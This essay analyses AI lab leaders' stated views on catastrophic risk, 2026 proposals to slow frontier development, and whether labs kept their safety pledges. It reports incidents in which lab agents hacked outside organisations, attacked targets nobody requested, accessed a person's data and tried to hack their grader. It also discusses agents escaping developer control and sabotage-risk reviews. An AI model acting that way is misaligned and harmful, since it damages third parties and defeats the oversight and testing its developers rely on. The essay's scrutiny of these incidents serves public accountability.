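There is too little evidence to judge the views of Liang Wenfeng, Zhang Peng and Eddie Wu on catastrophic risk. Liang, who runs DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and his best-known interviews are about research, hiring and open source. Zhang's company, Z.ai, signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, but a company can sign them for diplomatic reasons.

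Wu has been the most explicit about where he thinks AI is going. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, he called AGI a certainty and described self-improving superintelligence as the goal beyond it. American lab heads have also spoken enthusiastically about superintelligence and warned about it elsewhere, so we can't tell what Wu believes from one product speech.

Most of the autumn's argument about slowing down took place on X, which China blocks. A Chinese executive who didn't join in may have had no opinion, or no reason to share one with an American audience.

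### September 2026: agreement to slow down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

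Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

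He had rejected a pause in 2023 because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous behaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

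If better models always teach researchers more about alignment, a lab can always say that slowing down would be more useful after the next model. Amodei's answer to this objection depends on his claim that the dangerous capabilities are now 6 to 12 months away, so someone who doubts that estimate could accept the rest of his reasoning and keep building better models.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
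2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

For the third step, he ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing all models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. The comparison is weakest on inspection, because the pace of research in a data centre can't be seen in satellite photographs the way a missile silo can. Amodei concedes that checking compliance would be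 a challenge.

Altman replied that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Days earlier, he had dismissed Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation as staged. Coxon's public warning had started the debate. Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, and he pointed to his own standards body. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* carries his full post and identifies him as the chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist.

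The replies endorsed different plans. Amodei wants the company to hire monitors who work inside it. Hassabis wants them in an outside body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees. That body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if necessary, whereas Amodei thinks a slowdown is necessary now. Altman said the labs could start without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he also called for a compact between Washington and Beijing and said OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. Musk said Amodei was right but didn't specify what about.

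Zuckerberg disagreed. He said each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace, according to a Reuters round-up. He also said Meta had reached the frontier and was already working on the next step. His position assumes that a disaster would hurt mainly the lab that caused it. The July incident is a counterexample, since the victim was another company.

Altman's agreement with Amodei also had limits. In an October interview with Politico, he said the world would have to accept some bad consequences in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's self-determination. He called it an unacceptable bargain to avoid the risks by having a single San Francisco laboratory hold the technology and hand out its benefits, according to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026). These remarks are consistent with his September post if they are about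 who gets to use AI and the post is about how fast it improves. But they suggest that he will tolerate more misuse than Amodei will.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November the leaders began arguing about whether people should eventually let AI make decisions for them. At that month's DealBook Summit, Altman and Brockman said they strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On 22 November Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

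Three days later, Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic expect AI to become so capable that humanity should surrender some decisions to it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reprints Axios' follow-up. Axios' evidence was unnamed sources and a product slide, several years old, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei called the idea absurd the same day. He said he opposes handing over government but often favours automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently.

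The distinction is reasonable, but not all of his earlier remarks fit it. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around, a much larger role than driving a car. This was a forecast, and he may not want it to come true, but The Straits Times notes that his reply didn't address his past remarks.

Altman's record is also inconsistent. In February 2026 he told Forbes that he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI and would never stand in its way (Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*). Letting an AI run a company that builds superintelligence gives it more control than letting it drive a car, but less than letting it govern a country. Neither man has stated a rule that would settle such a case, so the dispute gives little reason to think that one of them would keep people in charge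 and the other wouldn't.

The leaders also seem to know little about what the other labs are doing. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that when Altman was asked at DealBook whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he answered "I don't know" and added that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either.

### Two proposals on 30 November

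Amodei published his second essay on November 30, along with news that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

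His main new argument is about full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement. He calls this "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, and thinks AI may be capable of it in the near future. As part of an outline for a federal law, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve the next one. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would use the time to study the new model, and a regulator could extend the period.

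Some of Amodei's critics are more worried than he is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. thezvi also sees no explanation of how Amodei would notice that safe development had become impossible, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. The answer would help outsiders distinguish Amodei's fear of losing to China from his confidence in his own methods.

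On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and say these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want labs to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

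Their proposal goes further than Amodei's waiting period in one respect, because it would cap AI capabilities, at least for a while, rather than only slow their growth. Altman admitted in a post on X that this wasn't "a natural position" for someone who loves technological acceleration, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

To measure intelligence for the proposal, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

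Regulators could compare labs this way only if every lab used the same text and adjusted for how its model divides words into tokens. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, so perplexity can be used to rank models but not to measure how far a model surpasses people. Altman and Brockman don't give a number for the limit or name a body that would enforce it.

OpenAI had other reasons to sound cautious by then. California's attorney general had sued it in mid-November, alleging that it failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegation. The company had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and wanted standards that would stop careful labs from falling behind. A less worried chief executive in Altman's position might have published something similar, though none of this makes the post insincere.

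### How widely the chief executives share the concern

| Leader | Accepts extinction-level risk? | Backs a coordinated slowdown? | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Government support; export controls on chips for China stay; no full stop |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes, though he played it down from late 2023 to 2025 | Yes | Shared standards for all frontier labs; commercial competition continues |
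| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, if it proves necessary | A US standards body would coordinate it |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Yes | Unclear | |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes | Yes | None stated in 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Dismissed it in 2016; in 2024 ruled it out only for the next year's work | No | Each lab sets its own pace |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Probably, from his 2025 paper | Unclear | |
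| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | Doubtful, from his 2024 remarks | Unclear | |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek; Zhang Peng, Z.ai; Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Unclear | Unclear | |

Four of the nine lab heads have said that AI could cause human extinction and have endorsed some kind of slowdown. They include the heads of all three companies that have topped Epoch AI's index, so concern is most common among the leaders of the labs most likely to build AGI first. Of the other five, Zuckerberg rejects a slowdown, Mensch has sounded sceptical, and the three Chinese heads' views are unknown.

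Concern is less common among leaders of the companies around the labs. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that labs train on, told CBS News that there was "no chance" of the world ending in 2030, and he opposes new regulation. Microsoft's leaders are closer to Amodei's view. Its president, Brad Smith, wants an "emergency brake" for AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shares Anthropic's emphasis on safety, but he thinks training Claude on ideas about consciousness, as Anthropic does, could make a superintelligent system impossible to control.

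### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that the warnings are a sales technique. Some say that a company that calls its product dangerous is advertising how powerful it is. Others say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to win rules that would restrict open models.

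The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whose start-up Argil makes AI video, makes a similar argument about Amodei's second essay. He argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that regulating labs with large legal teams lets those labs write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The exemption would protect a company like Argil, but a newcomer that caught up with Anthropic would face the same rules with less money.

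Lovely replied in December 2024 that if fear of extinction helped big technology companies, more of their leaders would spread it. Musk was then the only head of such a company who had said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Jeff Bezos had called the idea "overhyped", and Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven. This is good evidence against an industry-wide plan to spread fear. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful lab and so gains more from public fear than Nvidia does. The dismissals may be self-interested too, since Huang makes more money if the labs don't slow down.

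The dates are harder for the sceptics to explain. Legg was worried in 2011, Altman wrote his essay before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on AI's risks five years before Anthropic existed. One reader of Lovely's article objected that Altman's behaviour is consistent with exaggerating the danger to get OpenAI funded, then playing it down when safety became expensive. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015, because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and it was a natural view for him to hold. Lovely also quotes an unnamed lab employee who had discussed the subject privately with the main founders and found their concern usually genuine.

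Warnings also create legal risk for the labs. Advocacy organisations have sued Anthropic and other developers, and a chief executive who has spent years describing catastrophic harm in public will find it hard to plead ignorance in that lawsuit.

The market's reaction on 30 November shows that a warning can be good for business anyway. Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), although they had been volatile since the company's listing. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) links the fall to a passage in which Amodei, explaining a security measure, says that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own and that Claude has sped up the work. Investors took the passage as news about what Claude can do.

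So the warnings can be both sincere and profitable, and an outsider can't tell from the share price or the wording which motive is stronger. It helps more to compare what a leader asks of everyone with what he does alone. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is testing one of 14 days. A worried leader who can't let his lab fall behind would choose a number like that, and so would one who wanted credit for caution without giving up much.

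## Do the labs keep their safety promises?

Labs' promises are easier to check than their beliefs, at least when a lab has written down what it will do and when. The labs' most important written promises are in their safety frameworks. The strongest is the pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards fall short.

### How a framework is meant to bind a lab

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows the usual mechanism. For biological and chemical weapons, it works like this:

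1. Anthropic defines a dangerous capability. Here it is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Staff test new models for signs of that capability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, stronger safeguards must be in place. They include filters that screen conversations, rewards for outsiders who find holes, and protection against theft of the model's weights.
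4. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic waits. This is the pause pledge, and Anthropic has since changed it.

Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a weapons threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. Anthropic didn't have to pause, because the safeguards were ready.

Eight days before that release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. It argued that a weapons disaster would more likely come from many users tricking the model than from one theft. That may be right, but the lab relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it. Every framework has this weakness because the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and can revise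 the rules.

### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it was scaling up its AI faster than it could meet its own safety requirements, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk.

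Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, turns something like that exception into the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Of the industry list, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix keeps a promise to delay in two situations:

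- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

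Neither situation looks likely. Three labs had a reasonable claim to the lead in autumn 2026, so clear evidence that no other lab is close would be hard to find. The second promise no longer applies if even one rival is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race that includes a careless lab.

Since April, the policy has included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic calls this a clarification and says it was always free to pause.

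The promise to delay also depends on what "highly capable" means, and Anthropic has rewritten the definition twice. In February, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the definition is now met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

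Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding test. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and training becomes three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double speed, two years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Under the July version, steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the second condition, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace of research and AI restored it, the condition wouldn't be met, even though a lot of research would be automated. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

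Anthropic's models are getting closer to meeting the first condition. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, up from 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, scored models as low, medium, high or critical risk. Only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards could be released, and only those that scored "high" or below could "be developed further". OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, adding that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

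To use that clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has released such a system, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If no rival has released one, the requirement for safeguards stands, whether or not OpenAI is ahead. As worded in April 2025, OpenAI's promise is therefore firmer than Anthropic's current one.

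Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was looser from the start. If a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, the lab would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model below the danger threshold. The February 2025 version added that Google's adoption of these measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

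In its February 2025 framework, Meta told staff to "stop development" of any model with a critical risk they couldn't reduce. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that added to a danger already posed by a rival's model might not qualify. Meta has since published a more detailed framework. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers list Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as labs that have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

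### Is it pointless to pause alone?

Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

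The fact that rivals would keep going isn't enough to support this argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful lab's next model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 6%. If the careful lab stops, it removes its own 2% risk for as long as it waits. For the pause to make the world less safe, it has to add more than two percentage points of risk elsewhere, perhaps because customers move to the careless lab or the careful lab loses money and influence it would have used to improve the industry.

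That is quite plausible for a pause of several years, but much less so for a pause of a few weeks, since the top labs have often overtaken each other within weeks. Amodei also admits in a footnote that a lab can set an example for others when it isn't the leader, though less powerfully. thezvi cites this to argue that racing for first place isn't worth it. In November Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so it evidently doesn't believe that pausing alone is always pointless.

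The collective action problem already existed in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were strong rivals, but Anthropic made its promise anyway, hoping that other labs would copy the policy. They largely did, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But most of the labs that copied the idea gave themselves more flexibility than Anthropic had, and Anthropic then made its policy more like theirs.

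The argument for conditional promises is better than the argument against pausing. A promise to match careful rivals could help labs slow down together, if each could see what the others were doing. But four labs' promises depend partly on what their rivals do, so one reckless lab could release the others from much of what they promised.

### Did the labs move the goalposts?

Axios reports that the Institute's reviewers describe the changes as "moving the goalposts" and say the changes have undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The timing of Anthropic's change supports this criticism. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that tied specific safeguards to that threshold.

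However, Anthropic had already published the kind of risk analysis that the old policy would have required if Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. There is no public evidence that the company dropped the pledge in order to release a particular model.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke a promise. The company had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly. But Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and he himself says the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Someone who had joined Anthropic because of the pause pledge, for example, couldn't undo that choice when the policy changed.

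Many of the smaller revisions have also given Anthropic more room:

- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one.
- In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. A model now has to substitute for scarce world-class experts, where "significantly help" had been enough. The threshold for harm moved the other way, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse.
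- In July 2026 it stopped promising to show all regular-clearance staff its unredacted Risk Reports, which are its regular assessments of the danger from its models. At least 200 employees must now see them.

Some revisions have tightened the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect Anthropic's mission, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

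Anthropic has also missed some of its own requirements. It reviewed its first year under the policy and found four lapses, which it judged to pose minimal risk. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then made two changes that are defensible but made the policy easier to keep. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also removed a requirement to leave a sixfold safety margin before a threshold, because its methods couldn't measure the margin reliably.

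Anthropic may have lapsed again within weeks of version 3.0. That version required it to publish a risk discussion whenever it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant extra risk. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its risk analysis 42 days later, on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is unclear whether the company missed the 30-day deadline, because the period starts at the determination rather than at first internal use.

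According to the post, Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment, because a few outside customers had access before the announcement. That depends on whether a limited research programme counts as public. The post's view that the details probably don't matter much seems right as far as the level of danger is concerned, but an unclear deadline is hard to enforce even when everyone is acting in good faith.

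Anthropic has done better on some of its newer and softer goals. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that finds holes in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026. The company graded its own work, as it does for most of the roadmap.

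### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, and publish reports on what their models can do.

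In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question that could be answered yes from its documents.

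OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scoring at least 60%. They are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three questions about cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting staff access. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta. This matters for catastrophic risk because a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring on the lab's own servers.

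A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A careful company might keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping attackers. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

Another reason the total score is a poor guide to concern about catastrophe is that the questions also cover watermarks, child protection, and research on climate change and cancer, while none covers whether a company would hold back a dangerous model. Only four of the nine labs signed. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company gets full credit for things it would have done anyway.

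### The Seoul commitments and late system cards

The commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are closer to a pause pledge. Sixteen companies signed at first, including seven of the nine labs (DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't). They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

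Several labs never published the safety framework they promised at Seoul. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. Mistral and Z.ai still have none, so they have broken the Seoul promise that is easiest to check. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said a revised version would follow within three months, but didn't release it until August 2025.

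Other lapses involve system cards, which often contain the only public account of a model's safety tests:

- **Google:** It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card on 16 April. Google said the first release was experimental. That August, Time reported that 60 British politicians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests required by its framework.
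- **xAI:** Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and its card followed six weeks later. In the meantime, the company's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. xAI published a card with Grok 4.1 that November.
- **OpenAI:** It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't at the frontier.

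OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if GPT-4.1 added no new danger, though the public had to take the company's word for that. Google's is weaker, because calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the risk when anyone can use the model.

The labs could have run the tests, but these lapses show that a lab under commercial pressure may release a model before disclosing the results, so outsiders learn them too late to object. Google and xAI both improved after public criticism, which suggests that embarrassment has some effect.

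### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Labs never have enough computing power for everything they want to do, so keeping this promise would have meant giving up a substantial amount of other work.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the share of computing power it had been promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved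 its work to other groups.

The wording makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise. The 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a small amount next to what it uses now, and the four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI could also say that its other safety teams have used that much since. But the promise helped it recruit researchers, and the people who were promised the compute say they didn't get what they were offered, so this is still one of the clearest failures on the list.

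### Would compliance reviews help?

In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a lab has followed its own framework. The reviewer might read internal reports, interview staff and inspect the systems that monitor a model. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other industries showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell auditors about problems they hadn't reported to senior managers.

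Reviews also carry risks. An outsider with access to a lab's security systems could leak what it learns, and a careless review could give false reassurance. In the weakest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, which wouldn't achieve much, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the lab announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any decisions for the result. In the most thorough version, experts also examine technical systems, and the lab publishes a summary and delays some decisions until it complies in the most important areas.

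By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to compliance reviews. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises a review about once a year, limited to whether it followed its main procedures, but doesn't promise to publish the findings. AIWI, which works on whistleblowing in AI, mentions in passing an "RSP review with METR", a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In that review, Anthropic described how staff use its whistleblowing system. This may have been a compliance review, but no lab appears to have published the full results of one.

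METR's published reviews assess whether a lab's argument about risk is sound, not whether the lab kept its promises. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR saw an unredacted draft but had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. When METR (2026) reviewed part of the next year's Risk Report, it issued a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, so such reviews can at least change what a lab publishes.

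Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they use AI internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations outside their developers' control, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. A compliance review might have missed this risk, because a lab can follow every rule in its framework and still face a danger the framework doesn't address.

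Compliance reviews would be most useful for promises that depend on what rival labs do. Anthropic will match its rivals' safeguards only if it has strong evidence of what they are, and OpenAI can relax its own only after confirming that a rival lacks comparable ones. Labs now have to guess what safeguards their rivals have or rely on what those rivals say about themselves.

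## What have the labs given up for safety?

What the labs gave up for safety in 2025 and 2026 is some of the best evidence of how much it matters to them, because months spent keeping a model off the market can't be undone. Promises are weaker evidence, since a lab can rewrite one before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. Some of the sacrifices were smaller than they seem, though.

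### Why a costly act is better evidence than a statement

A costly signal is a sacrifice that is evidence of an actor's motives because an actor without those motives would rarely make it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a lab concerned about safety is to make the sacrifice than an unconcerned lab.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a lab is concerned about catastrophe. Its chief executive then publishes a warning. Warnings also bring attention and investors, so 90% of concerned labs and 70% of unconcerned labs would publish one. Out of 100 labs of each kind, that is 90 concerned labs and 70 unconcerned ones. The warning therefore raises the chance that this lab is concerned only from 50% to 90 / (90 + 70), or about 56%.

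Now suppose the lab accepts a delay that 60% of concerned labs and 20% of unconcerned labs would accept. Starting again from even odds, the chance that the lab is concerned is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%. The delay is stronger evidence of concern than the warning, even though fewer concerned labs would accept it, because so few unconcerned labs would.

Even a large sacrifice isn't enough to show that a lab is concerned about safety, because circumstances can push an unconcerned lab into making it too. If a lab's model has just broken into another company, perhaps 90% of concerned labs and 60% of unconcerned labs would stop training for a while to avoid a lawsuit. That pause would raise the estimated chance that the lab is concerned only from 50% to 60%. How much a sacrifice shows therefore depends on what the lab gave up, for how long, what prompted it, and whether anyone outside the lab can verify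 it.

### The break-ins behind the pauses

Several of the 2026 pauses followed incidents in which AI models broke into real organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed one such case on 5 August. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

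All of these incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking ability. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access, and Anthropic described a similar error in tests it ran with a partner. OpenAI's failure went further. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, its models had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months of training, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack.

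Anthropic gave more detail in the prospectus for its stock listing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four Anthropic models reached outside systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, and one changed another organisation's settings and accessed a person's data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. It suspended some hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

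The number of victims in each lab's first disclosure is a poor measure of how much the lab cares about safety. OpenAI and Meta reported the fewest, with one each, and Anthropic and Google reported the most, with three each. But Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and a lab that reviewed fewer would probably have found fewer. Google reported its break-ins four months after they happened, and only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. A lab that had 10 break-ins and reported 8 would look four times worse than a lab that had 20 and reported 2, despite having half as many. A lab that tests hacking ability more often also gives its models more chances to escape.

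Who noticed the problem and what the lab did next are more revealing. The victim noticed OpenAI's attack, and a newspaper pressed Google for an answer. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, but it announced them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and may not have looked without it. Anthropic also played them down at first. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it wrote to Congress that the incidents mostly reflected the faulty test set-up rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

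### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

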